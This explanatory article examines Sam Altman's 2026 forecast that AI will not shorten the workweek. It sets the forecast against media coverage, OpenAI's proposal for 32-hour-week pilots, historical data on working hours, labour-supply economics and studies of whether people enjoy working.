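# Sam Altman's forecast that AI will not shorten the workweek

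## What did Sam Altman say about AI and the workweek?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In July 2026 he told a podcast host that he did not expect AI to produce the very short workweek that technology has long seemed likely to bring. He argued that people will stay busy because they keep finding new things to want, compare themselves with one another, and like to be useful. He expected this to hold even after superintelligence, the industry's word for AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work.

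Altman was answering a hope much older than AI, that technology would shorten the workweek. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week in 1930. When a tool lets someone finish a job sooner, the worker could take the saved hours as leisure. But those hours can also go into producing more, or the employer can keep output the same and employ fewer people. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026), the promise early in the generative AI boom was that most people could work fewer hours, presumably for the same pay. The US senator Bernie Sanders has argued that workers should get back the time that AI tools save them, rather than be given more tasks.

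### The exchange on Relentless

Ti Morse interviews founders, many of them in hardware, on a podcast called Relentless. Morse talked with Altman for just under seventy minutes in the episode *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), released on 25 July. The remarks that made the news were only a few sentences long.

Hola's *Sam Altman has bad news* (2026) contains the longest published passage of Altman's remarks. Altman began with technology's old promise that people would work less and "have all this leisure". He said the promise had partly come true, since "it has gone in that direction": people live better in many ways, and their free time exceeds what people had at "many previous points" in the past. But "we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale", he said, and added: "I don't expect AI to change that."

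TechSpot overstated Altman's concession, paraphrasing it as a claim that people have more leisure now than in any other period. His phrase, "many previous points," makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to…* (Tangermann, 2026) omits the concession.

Altman reasoned that "our expectations go up" and "we always want more", which he believed drives the economy. He said he admired people's habit of finding new things "to create for each other, to want for ourselves". He also described "a relative game" in which people are "very focused on how they're doing relative to other people". He thought people want to be useful as well as to have money and status, and he expected that wish to be useful to survive whatever AI learns to do. He therefore predicted that in a post-superintelligence world everybody will be "much busier than we thought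 we were supposed to be". He said people will keep complaining about it, "but secretly we're going to be happy."

Morse also asked whether human work would still matter once AI does so much of it. "It won't feel like that," Altman answered, apparently meaning that human work won't feel pointless. For example, he thought people will value cooking for each other "long after robots can do a great job cooking food". He also expected "lots of great jobs" and said most existing jobs would adapt more than it feels like they should.

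### Four hours or four days

Altman spoke of a four-hour workweek, which means almost no paid work and is also the title of a 2007 book by Timothy Ferriss. Several headline writers changed the phrase. Hola announced bad news for anyone hoping for "a four-day workweek", and TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* explained why AI "won't result in a four-day working week". TechSpot quoted him correctly but introduced the story as an explanation of why people aren't working "four-hour days", or 20 hours over five days. Tangermann's headline dropped the number and ruled out a shorter week of any length.

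A four-day week here means about 32 hours over four days with no cut in weekly pay. People sometimes also use the term for a compressed week, which fits the usual hours into fewer, longer days, such as four days of ten hours. A compressed week gives workers an extra day off without reducing their total hours, and it requires no advance in technology.

The gap between Altman's phrase and the headlines is large. A four-day week of 32 hours is a fifth shorter than a 40-hour week, while a four-hour week is nine tenths shorter. To keep weekly output the same, workers would have to produce 25 per cent more per hour in the four-day week (40/32 = 1.25) and ten times as much per hour in the four-hour week (40/4 = 10). If output per hour grew by 2 per cent a year and workers took all of the growth as free time, with no rise in weekly pay after inflation, they would reach 32 hours in about 11 years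 and four hours in about 116.

A person can agree with everything Altman said about the four-hour week and still expect a four-day week. Taken literally, his forecast is very safe. But he may have used the phrase loosely, to mean any life of hardly working, and his reasons also count against smaller cuts. If people always want more, they will still want more when they work 36 hours a week. The headline writers misreported his number, but the broader forecast they substituted is a fair guess at where his argument leads, and it is more interesting to test.

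Other executives have made their own forecasts of AI's effect on the workweek. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, expects a week of three and a half days, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, reports that Dimon said four days or three and a half, within a few decades. He also reports that the financier Anthony Scaramucci foresees a three- or four-day week in our lifetimes and that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has suggested a two-day week. Elon Musk went furthest, telling an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. These forecasts mostly don't flatly contradict Altman's. Three and a half eight-hour days make 28 hours, seven times the four-hour week that Altman ruled out. Even if work became optional, as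 Musk predicts, people could still stay busy because they like it.

| Week | Hours | Cut from 40 hours | Extra output per hour needed to keep weekly output the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed week | 40 | none | none |
| Four-day week | 32 | 20% | 25% |
| Dimon's three and a half days | 28 | 30% | 43% |
| Gates's two days | 16 | 60% | 150% |
| Altman's "four-hour workweek" | 4 | 90% | 900% |

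### The argument behind the forecast

Reporters tended to boil Altman's case down to people enjoying work. "We just love to work" was TechRadar's version. That is only part of it. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Earlier technology gave people more leisure but never the near-workless week.
2. Wants grow with means. People who can make more think of more to make and more to have.
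3. People judge how they are doing by looking at others.
4. People want to be useful to others, and AI won't remove that wish.
5. So people will be busy after superintelligence. They will complain, and "secretly" they will be happy.

The point about earlier technology describes a past pattern but doesn't by itself explain why AI should follow it. The reasons are growing wants, comparison with others and the wish to be useful. Any one of them might be enough to keep people working, but they have quite different implications.

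If people keep working because they want more and more, they at least get the things they worked for. But when everyone puts in an extra hour to get ahead of everyone else, nobody moves up and each person has an hour less free time. A reader could accept that rivalry keeps hours long and conclude that people are trapped rather than secretly happy.

The wish to be useful is not particularly tied to pay. People mostly cook for each other at home, without pay. If paid work fell to ten hours a week and people spent the rest of their time cooking and looking after their parents, they would be busy and useful, as Altman expects, but the workweek would be much shorter. Altman treats being busy as if it meant working long hours for an employer.

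Altman seems to have been thinking this way for a while. At an OpenAI event in April 2026, a panellist said that visiting a robot café was "the most underwhelming experience", because he found he wanted a barista who smiled and asked about his day. The transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) suggests that this was Altman, since the next panellist to take up the question credits him with the point. The anecdote supports the idea that people will keep wanting things from other people, but it isn't evidence of how many hours the barista would choose to work.

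Altman's claim about happiness is the hardest part of his forecast to check. He also predicted that people would complain, so a survey in which workers complain about their hours would not count against the claim. Testing it requires other evidence of how people feel, or evidence of what they choose when they are actually offered more free time.

TechSpot objected that Altman seems to assume everyone has a satisfying, creative career, and found it hard to imagine people in monotonous jobs turning down fewer hours at the same pay. That seems right, and it shows that Altman's "we" groups together people with very different jobs. But it doesn't quite refute him, because he was forecasting what would happen at mass scale, and many people can want shorter hours without getting them.

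Altman's argument, that workers will keep their hours because they want what the hours bring them, leaves out employers. Schawbel, who runs a workplace research firm and has studied the four-day week for seven years, also expects hours to stay about the same, but because companies use the gains to get more output without asking workers what they want. When a firm finds that its staff can process three reports in the time they used to need for two, it assigns a fourth. The two men make the same forecast, but their explanations would call for completely different remedies, if one thinks there should be a remedy.

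### OpenAI's proposal for a 32-hour week

Less than four months before the podcast, OpenAI had suggested a shorter workweek. On 6 April 2026 it published a 13-page paper with ideas for governments facing superintelligence. According to Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the paper. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, in OpenAI's newsletter, credits the company's policy and research teams jointly. The paper's ideas range from a public wealth fund to plans for containing dangerous AI systems. One is the "efficiency dividend", OpenAI's name for passing productivity gains from AI on to workers as better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours.

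OpenAI's paper proposes that governments give employers and unions incentives for "time-bound 32-hour/four-day workweek pilots" at full pay, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Output and service would have to hold steady during the pilot. Afterwards, the employer would turn the reclaimed hours into a permanent shorter week, "bankable paid time off", or both. The paper ties improvements in workers' benefits to "when routine workload declines and operating costs fall", as quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*.

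This proposal is cautious. It obliges no employer to do anything, and because output must stay constant, output per hour has to rise by 25 per cent before the week can permanently shrink to 32 hours. A firm where AI had raised hourly output by 10 per cent could cut the week only to about 36 hours. Bankable time off would not shorten the ordinary week either. An employee who kept working 40 hours and banked eight of them would earn a week's leave for every five weeks worked, which many people might prefer.

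Altman promoted the paper without committing to any particular idea in it. "Some will be good. Some will be bad," he told Allen and VandeHei (2026) in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, a column for the news site Axios. That afternoon, at the event OpenAI hosted on its own forum, he described the contents as early ideas to start a discussion and said "maybe we're wrong and maybe no change at all is required".

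A colleague on the panel then brought up the 32-hour week. He grouped it with extra unemployment insurance as a "counter-cyclical" measure to have ready in case AI disrupts the economy, and he thought many such measures would be quite disruptive in the world as it is. In the paper, the shorter week is a dividend that a firm shares out when AI has made it more productive. On the panel it sounded more like a way to reduce the harm in hard times, presumably by spreading the remaining work over more people. A government paying for a shorter week would want to know which purpose it served, because a firm might have a dividend to share years before AI disrupted the economy.

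Most critics questioned OpenAI's motives or the lack of a way to carry out the paper's ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out", though she thought the paper deserved a serious reading. Soribel Feliz, a former AI adviser in the US Senate, had heard nearly all of it in Senate sessions in 2023 and 2024 and said it didn't explain how to build real mechanisms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher. He wrote that changes this large won't simply emerge, and that on that reading the paper is "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) noted that the paper came out as rivals were closing in on OpenAI and before a planned stock-market listing. Allen and VandeHei,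 whose outlet has a licensing deal with OpenAI, also saw corporate strategy in the paper.

Those objections could apply to any item on the list, but one commentator addressed the four-day week specifically, on Times Radio the day after publication. Actionable Futurist's write-up, *AI, Superintelligence and the Four-Day Week* (2026), calls a four-day week "politics, not a product feature". It argues that OpenAI cannot give anyone a shorter week, and that AI tools often intensify work because people are given more to do. This objection is more useful than the others because it holds even if OpenAI was sincere.

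### Whether the forecast and the proposal conflict

OpenAI suggested trials of a 32-hour week, and Altman later doubted that a four-hour week would ever arrive. Headlines made this look like a reversal by Altman, which isn't quite accurate. In April TechRadar published *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*, but in July it told readers not to expect one. Angelo's headline described the four-day week as part of Altman's own "big pitch".

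OpenAI's proposal and Altman's forecast are compatible, because OpenAI described something governments could encourage and Altman described what he expects to happen. The forecast could even be a reason for the proposal, since incentives would be unnecessary if firms and workers were going to shorten the week on their own.

The reasoning behind them is harder to reconcile. The pilots depend on output staying constant while hours fall. On the podcast, Altman's central claim was that people with better tools want more, and that this drives the economy. If he's right, output is unlikely to stay constant, and an employer who had freed eight hours a week would soon find a use for them. He would also have to explain why time off is much of a benefit to people who are secretly happy to be busy. He could answer that someone can have a full and busy life while working 32 hours a week. He hasn't said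 this, and if he did, he would be conceding that his argument has little to do with the four-day week.

By early June, the proposal had not visibly led to a trial either. With the paper, OpenAI offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models, for work on these and related ideas. On 9 June the company wrote that it had received more than 400 responses, had closed submissions and was reviewing potential grant recipients. That update, at the head of OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), does not mention a 32-hour pilot at OpenAI or at a company it funds. Grants of that size suit studies but would not go far towards incentives for employers.

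Altman has continued to talk about work, but has focused on founders. In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 7 September, he described a generation trying out ideas faster than anyone could before, and said that "the economics have been reset" for starting a business. Axios cautioned that most people are doers who don't feel they have the time or the AI skills to start one. An article in Hola from the same day also quotes Altman on working hours, but those quotations date from July.

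Earlier in 2026, TechRadar reported, Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He said OpenAI's technological predictions from the time of ChatGPT's launch had been "roughly right", but its ideas about the social and economic consequences had been "pretty wrong". His workweek forecast is also about social and economic consequences, so this assessment affects how much weight the forecast can carry.

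## Has technology shortened the workweek before?

Technology has shortened the workweek a great deal, though most of the change came before 1950. In 1870 a full-time industrial worker in Europe or North America typically worked more than 60 hours a week, compared with a little over 40 a century later. Output per hour rose many times over during the same century, so Altman was right that technology's old promise of shorter hours has partly come true. It is less clear why the week hasn't shrunk further, or whether his explanation, that people always want more, fits what happened.

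### Weekly hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, collected the weekly hours of full-time production workers outside farming in 14 countries. Our World in Data uses their series, which ends in 2000, for its long-run charts.

| Weekly hours | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 62.0 | 58.3 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 39.7 |
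| United Kingdom | 56.9 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Germany | 67.6 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 48.2 | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| France | 66.1 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 |
| Average of 14 countries | 64.3 | 57.0 | 47.8 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

The fall was uneven. More than a third of it came in the 16 years after 1913, and in the United States nearly half did. Huberman and Minns attribute that timing to political and social pressure after the First World War, when the new International Labour Organization was urging countries to adopt a standard working day. No new machine explains it, and productivity had been rising for decades without a cut of that size. But the economic historian Robert Whaples, whom they cite, found that rising pay was the "most important force" in shortening the American week.

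New technology has sometimes come with longer hours. Whaples quotes an estimate that annual hours across the American economy probably rose by around 10 per cent over the nineteenth century. One likely reason is the move from farms to factories. *A Century of Work and Leisure* (Ramey and Francis, 2009) reports that American farm workers averaged 46 hours a week in 1900, while manufacturing workers averaged 53 to 59. Measuring from factory workers' hours therefore exaggerates how much hours have fallen since for the workforce as a whole.

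After 1950, the decline in American working hours slowed, and by some measures it stopped. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds that the average week was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980. Schawbel gives lower figures, 38 hours in 1950 and 34 today, and concludes that nearly a century of technology shortened the week by four hours. But 1950 is a poor starting point, because the industrial week had already shortened by about 20 hours by then.

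His 34 also looks like the number from the US government's survey of employers. That survey counts hours per job, so it records a person with two part-time jobs as working two short weeks. Huberman and Minns declined to use it because it put the American workweek at 33 hours in 1990, about five fewer than in Europe, which they thought unrealistic. The American workweek may have stalled or may still be slowly shrinking, depending partly on which survey one trusts.

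Workers also gained time off that weekly hours don't measure. By 1940 the typical American schedule was eight hours a day, five days a week, and Our World in Data notes that later reductions came largely as holidays, leave and earlier retirement. Apart from their regular weekly rest, American production workers had four days off a year in 1870 and 20 in 2000, while Dutch workers went from four to more than 37.

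Annual hours reflect both the shorter week and the extra days off. In the United States, they fell from 3,096 per worker in 1870 to 2,008 in 1950, but only to 1,878 by 2000. In Germany, they fell from 2,372 in 1950 to 1,463 in 2000. Both countries had computers and electric motors, so technology can't explain why German hours fell further. Labour law and unions are the more likely explanation.

### Hours per adult and over a lifetime

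Hours per worker are not enough to test Altman's prediction that people would stay busy, because the number of people with jobs also changes. A country where every adult works 38 hours a week may be busier than one where only half the adults work, for 53 hours each.

Ramey and Francis reconstructed how Americans aged 14 and over divided their time between paid work, unpaid work at home, school and leisure. Between 1900 and 2005, the average worker's week fell from 53 hours to less than 38. But the share of people with jobs rose, so hours per person of working age fell by much less. Among people aged 25 to 54, hours per person didn't fall at all, because women's paid work increased enough to offset the decline in men's.

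The time didn't become leisure at home either. Women in that age group did much less housework and childcare, especially after 1965, but men did more, and unpaid work per person fell by only half an hour a week over the century. The hours that teenagers and young adults stopped working went almost entirely into school. People over 65 gained the most leisure, 14 hours a week. Averaged over everyone, leisure rose by about 10 per cent, while output per hour rose to more than nine times its 1900 level.

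| Measure (United States) | Change | Does it help Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual hours per worker, 1870–2000 (Huberman and Minns) | 3,096 to 1,878 | Not much |
| Weekly hours per worker, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | Down almost 16 | Not much |
| Weekly hours per person of working age, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | Down 5 to 6 | Somewhat |
| Weekly hours per person aged 25–54, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | No change | Yes |
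| Weekly leisure per person, 1900–2005 (Ramey and Francis) | Up about 4 | Yes |
| Expected years in the labour force, 1880–1995 (Huberman and Minns) | 40.1 to 40.3 | Yes, taken alone |

Paid working hours for 25- to 54-year-olds as a group did not change over a century of major inventions, which is probably the best historical evidence for Altman's forecast.

Using five decades of surveys in which Americans recorded how they spent their time, Aguiar and Hurst found in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that men gained roughly six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight. Men gained by doing less paid work and women by doing less unpaid work at home. Their working paper compares this to an extra five to ten weeks of holiday a year. These gains are hard to reconcile with Ramey and Francis, who found that 25- to 54-year-olds had gained five hours by 1980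 and lost them again by 2005. Different definitions of leisure and different age groups may account for some of the gap. Even the larger estimate is small compared with the growth in output, though nine extra hours a week is not negligible.

Huberman and Minns cite an estimate that an American entering the labour force in 1880 could expect to spend 40.1 years in it, compared with 40.3 years for one entering in 1995. Multiplying those years by their figures for annual hours gives roughly 122,000 hours of work for the earlier career and 75,000 for the later one. Ramey and Francis found that lifetime leisure rose by almost half during the twentieth century, but nearly all of the increase came from people living longer, which owes little to labour-saving machines.

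The most recent international figures tend to support Altman's forecast. Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026), in *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, measured hours per person of working age up to 2019. From the mid-1990s these rose in every G7 country except the United States, where they peaked in the early 2000s and then declined. In 20 other rich countries the average person worked 85 per cent as much as an American in the 1990s and 92 per cent as much in the 2010s. The gap narrowed because more people in the other countries had jobs, while changes in hours per worker had little effect. So during the decades when the internet arrived, adults in most large rich economies did more paid work, even though individual workers weren't working longer weeks.

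### Keynes's fifteen hours

The most famous forecast of a short week is Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote it at the start of the Depression to counter what he called a bad attack of economic pessimism. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, and assumed the higher figure for the sake of argument. He thought the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly solved by then if there were no important wars or population growth.

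Keynes knew the objection that people always want more, and he answered it by distinguishing absolute needs from relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only if meeting them makes people "feel superior to" their fellows. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But he thought absolute needs could fairly soon be met to the point where people would prefer to spend further energy on something other than economic gain.

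Keynes's 15-hour week was his estimate of how much people would want to work for the sake of working, not a calculation of the labour that the economy of 2030 would require. He thought that for ages to come people would need to do some work to be contented, a streak he called "the old Adam", and he wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible. He guessed that three hours a day would satisfy most people.

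Keynes was closer to Altman than the usual contrast between them suggests. He accepted that wants driven by comparison with others have no natural limit and that idleness makes people miserable. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" once people no longer had to struggle. The two men differ over how much work people need to stay content and whether ordinary wants ever diminish.

The growth Keynes predicted came true, despite a world war he had assumed would not happen. Ramey and Francis calculate that American output per hour in 2005 was 5.6 times its 1930 level, and Friedman found in 2015 that output per person was on course for the full eightfold rise. Paid work and housework are also more evenly shared than they were, as Keynes hoped. But the average American full-time week, which Friedman puts at 47 hours in 1930, was still about 39 in 2007, far above the 15 hours Keynes predicted for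 2030, now four years away.

### What a pay rise does to hours

Suppose a woman earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. Better technology makes her twice as productive, and her pay doubles to $40 an hour.

Suppose a worker's pay doubles from $20 to $40 an hour. Each hour she takes off now costs her $40 instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But she could also earn her old weekly pay of $800 in 20 hours instead of 40, so she can better afford free time. This is the income effect. If the two are equally strong, she stays at 40 hours and earns $1,600. If the income effect is somewhat stronger, she might cut back to 35 hours and earn $1,400, with more money and more free time than before.

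Keynes assumed a very strong income effect. Economists who model long-run growth have usually assumed that the two effects cancel exactly, largely because hours per adult in the United States showed no trend after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that this postwar American record is an exception. Across 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, hours per head of population fell by a little under half a per cent a year. American hours per adult held steady after the war only because a steep rise in the share of people with jobs offset a continued fall in hours per worker. Their evidence for the fall in hours per worker comes from employers' records of the kind Huberman and Minns distrust, but the international pattern doesn't depend on those records. The version published in 2020 makes the same case.

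Their explanation is that the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect. They divide the long-run fall in hours, roughly 0.4 per cent a year, by long-run productivity growth, roughly 2 per cent a year. That gives an elasticity of hours of about −0.2, meaning a 1 per cent rise in productivity goes with a 0.2 per cent fall in hours. The woman in the example, with her pay doubled, would work 40 × 2^(−0.2) hours, or just under 35.

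### How long a four-day week would take

The same formula also gives the productivity growth needed for a shorter week. To get from 40 hours to h hours, output per hour must rise by a factor of (40/h)^5, where the exponent is 1/0.2 = 5.

| Week | Rise in output per hour | Years at 2% growth | Years at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 1.95 times | 34 | 17 |
| 32 hours (the four-day week) | 3.05 times | 56 | 28 |
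| 28 hours (Dimon's forecast) | 5.9 times | 90 | 45 |
| 15 hours (Keynes's forecast) | 135 times | 248 | 125 |
| 4 hours (Altman's phrase) | 100,000 times | 581 | 294 |

People take only about a fifth of growth as free time and the rest as goods. At 2 per cent growth, they would therefore reach a four-day week in 56 years, rather than the 11 it would take if all the growth became free time. Their weekly pay would by then be about 2.4 times what it is now.

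On these numbers, Altman's literal forecast would hold for centuries. Whether the version in the headlines, that AI won't bring a four-day week, also holds depends on how much AI speeds up productivity growth. At 2 per cent a year, nearly everyone working today would retire before getting a four-day week. If AI doubled that rate to 4 per cent, people who are 30 today could have one before they retire.

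The calculation depends on the elasticity of −0.2, and other estimates imply a slower fall in hours or none. Boppart and Krusell themselves cite an older comparison of 18 countries that gave about −0.11, which would put the four-day week roughly a century away at 2 per cent growth. Friedman's figures for hours and Ramey and Francis's for productivity imply about −0.1 for the United States since 1930. Birinci and colleagues fit their model to differences in hours between countries with different taxes, and get 0.06 for the typical person who has a job. If that figure held for long-run growth, higher pay would not shorten the week.

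Keynes's forecast implies an elasticity of about −0.55, well outside this range. At −0.2, his eightfold growth would have cut the 47-hour week of 1930 to 31 hours. So he could have been right about the growth and about people choosing more free time, and still have been wrong about the workweek by a factor of two.

A constant elasticity also assumes that people respond to every doubling of pay in the same way. The evidence covers a century and a half in which hours roughly halved, and the last row of the table extrapolates far beyond that. Under the formula, the workweek never reaches zero, however rich people get, but Boppart and Krusell think it reasonable that some people with enough wealth would choose not to work at all.

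In their model, people also choose their own hours, and tastes stay the same across generations. That is hard to reconcile with the sudden drop in hours after 1913, which came at least partly from politics. Fitting an elasticity to the whole period treats any reductions won by unions and governments as effects of productivity, so hours might fall more slowly in a future without similar pressure.

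Finally, pay has to rise with productivity. Workers can't afford more free time if the gains go to somebody else, and Friedman thinks this is the main reason Keynes went wrong. After inflation, the median American family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then to 2012. In 2013 prices, the average hourly wage of private non-farm workers in non-supervisory jobs nearly doubled from 1947 to 1973, to $21.23, but had slipped to $20.13 by 2013. The workweek stopped shrinking at about the same time as pay stopped growing.

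The coincidence doesn't prove Friedman's case, but it weakens the claim that the American stall shows people's wants are endless, because many of the workers concerned had no pay rise to spend on goods or exchange for shorter hours. It also means the years in the table are too optimistic if the gains from AI go mostly to the technology's owners.

### Do people always want more?

Altman's claim that "we always want more" does not fully explain long hours, because people in Boppart and Krusell's model also always want more, and their workweek still gets shorter.

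One of the simpler cases in Boppart and Krusell shows why. Suppose the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises, in proportion to spending raised to the power −σ. The higher σ (sigma) is, the faster people tire of having more. If σ is 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of the next dollar. A worker whose hourly pay doubles then earns twice as many dollars from an extra hour, each worth half as much to her, so she has no reason to change her hours. If σ is above 1, the dollars lose value faster than her pay rises, and she works less. With a standard assumption about how tiring extra hours are, an elasticity of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of 1.5. Doubling her spending then cuts the value of the next dollar to about 35 per cent of what it was, so she still wants more money, but not enough to work as many hours for it.

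So Altman needs a stronger claim than the one he made, that the value of extra income will fall no faster than hourly pay rises, generation after generation. New products are the best reason to think this might be true. If higher pay could only buy more bread and coal, people would soon have enough, but it also buys air travel and medical treatments that didn't exist when their grandparents were working. Altman's remark that people keep finding new things to create for each other fits this explanation. Rivalry could also keep extra income valuable, if people want things because others have them.

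Huberman and Minns, drawing on the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, write that postwar American unions gave up on shorter hours as workers "joined the drive to stock up on consumer goods". Yet their table shows the American workweek falling by more than three and a half hours between 1950 and 1970, when cars and televisions were spreading fastest, and levelling off afterwards. The consumer-goods explanation fits annual hours per worker better, since those fell by only about 3 per cent from 1950 to 1973. New goods seem to have slowed the decline in hours, but there is little sign that they could stop it while pay was rising quickly.

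Altman also assumes that new wants will be for things people must work more to buy, but many inventions mainly make free time better. A television or a games console is worth little to someone who is never home. A $500 console that provides a thousand hours of entertainment costs 50 cents an hour, so the main constraint is having the time to use it. Economists commonly cite the falling cost of leisure, alongside rising incomes, as a reason for the long decline in working hours.

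Aguiar and Hurst later joined Mark Bils and Kerwin Charles to study the effect on young American men, with video games as the leading example. Birinci and colleagues summarise their 2021 paper as finding that rising returns to leisure were important in explaining why young men were working less. But Birinci and colleagues attribute most of the wider fall in American hours since 2000 to public health benefits for people without jobs, so better games explain at most part of it. Still, technology gave these young men something new to want, and they seem to have worked less because of it.

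Epstein and Kimball (2021), in *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, show that if work steadily becomes more pleasant, hours can stay roughly constant even when the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect. Ramey and Francis raise the same possibility, since the average office worker today probably enjoys the job more than the average factory worker did in 1900. This explanation would support Altman's view better than endless wants do. People who keep long hours because the work has become bearable, or even good, are much closer to "secretly happy" than people who keep them to pay for the next purchase.

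## Do people enjoy working?

Altman's forecast ends with a claim about feelings: people will complain about being busy, but secretly they will be happy. Someone who says that people enjoy working could mean at least four things:

1. Work feels good while people are doing it.
2. Having work makes their lives better as a whole.
3. They would do some work even if they didn't need the money.
4. They would rather work the last few hours of a full week than have those hours free.

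The length of the workweek depends most directly on how people feel about the last few hours they work, which economists call the marginal hours. Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week. She enjoys the first 30, mostly in the classroom, more than anything she would do at home. She spends the last ten marking, and by then she would rather be with her family. She enjoys her work on average, her life is better for having it, and she would keep teaching if she inherited a fortune. She may like being useful, as Altman said people do, but she would still accept a 30-hour week at the same pay.

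Most of the research is about work as a whole or an average hour of it. There is much less evidence about marginal hours.

### How work feels at the time

People speak well of their jobs when researchers ask about them in general terms. In older surveys, they ranked working near the top of 28 activities for enjoyment, behind time with their children, trips and time with friends. Kahneman and colleagues argue in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004) that such questions bring idealised examples to mind. They asked about particular moments instead, using the Day Reconstruction Method. 909 employed American women divided their previous working day into episodes and rated 12 feelings from 0 to 6 for each one.

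Work ranked 15th out of 16 activities for pleasant feelings, with an average score of 3.62, ahead of only commuting. It also had the highest scores for unpleasant feelings and impatience. But unpleasant feelings averaged only 0.97, so the women's working hours were more pleasant than unpleasant overall. They also felt more competent at work (4.45) than while relaxing (4.05) or watching television (3.95), which fits Altman's idea that people like to be useful.

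Looking after children scored 3.86, not far above work, but few people would conclude that parents wish they had no children. A low score for how people feel during an activity doesn't show that they would be better off without it, because the score leaves out whatever makes the activity seem worthwhile afterwards.

A much larger British study, *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013), produced a similar ranking. It analysed 1.3 million responses from 20,946 people with jobs who used an app called Mappiness. The app alerted them at random moments and asked them to rate how happy and how relaxed they felt from 0 to 100, and to tick what they were doing. The study compared each person's ratings while working with their ratings at other times. People rated their happiness at about 69 when they weren't working and 61 when they were. After allowing for other things people were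 doing at the same time, work ranked 39th out of 40 activities. Only being ill in bed ranked lower, reducing happiness by 20 points, compared with five for work.

The app's users were younger than the British population and had roughly twice the typical household income. Bryson and MacKerron thought that people in general might enjoy work even less, since they have worse jobs on average.

Bryson and MacKerron concluded that people need to be paid to work, as economists have traditionally assumed, but their results are slightly more favorable to work than that implies. The drop in happiness during work was about half as large when people worked at home, and it disappeared when they chatted while working. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, the drop shrank from about eight points to less than one. This suggests that people mind the strain of work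 more than the work itself, though the comparison may understate the drop, since feeling relaxed is a large part of feeling happy.

The app also produced some evidence on marginal hours. On weekdays between 8am and 6pm, working lowered happiness by about five points compared with not working at the same time of day. After 6pm or at the weekend, the drop was nearly 50% larger, either because the work feels worse then or because the free time it replaces is better. The comparison is based on when people work, not how many hours they have already worked, so it can't show how a fifth weekday feels after four. Still, it suggests that an average hour of work is a poor guide to the hours people would give up first.

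Other studies have been more favourable to work. *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 59 studies that measured the same people's feelings both at work and away from it. It found no significant difference in pleasant feelings. Unpleasant feelings were stronger at work, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. That is about the same as the difference in unpleasant feelings between watching television and playing board games.

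Work probably looks better in the pooled studies because of which feelings the researchers asked about. People were more alert and interested at work than elsewhere, but they were also more stressed and frustrated, were less happy, and enjoyed themselves less. Averaging all the pleasant feelings together therefore shows no gap, while Bryson and MacKerron, who analysed only how happy and how relaxed people felt, found a clear one. Altman used the word "happy", and across the 16 studies that measured happiness, people were slightly less happy at work.

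The results also depended on when people were asked. When people reported their feelings on the spot, pleasant feelings were at least as strong at work as elsewhere. When they reconstructed the previous day, as the women in Kahneman's study did, they rated work clearly worse. Biskup and colleagues suggest that people remembering a day rely on a general belief that work is unpleasant. If so, people remember their jobs as a little worse than they were, which is roughly what Altman thinks. However, the difference was sensitive to a couple of unusual studies, and the British app, which also recorded feelings on the spot, is a large exception.

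### Absorbed in work but wishing to be elsewhere

The best support for Altman's word "secretly" comes from research on flow, which is being so absorbed in a demanding task that one loses track of time. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) followed 78 workers for a week, signalling them at random times to record what they were doing and how they felt. The great majority of flow experiences happened at work. Yet the workers were more motivated in their free time, and at work they more often wished they were doing something else. Later researchers called this the paradox of work.

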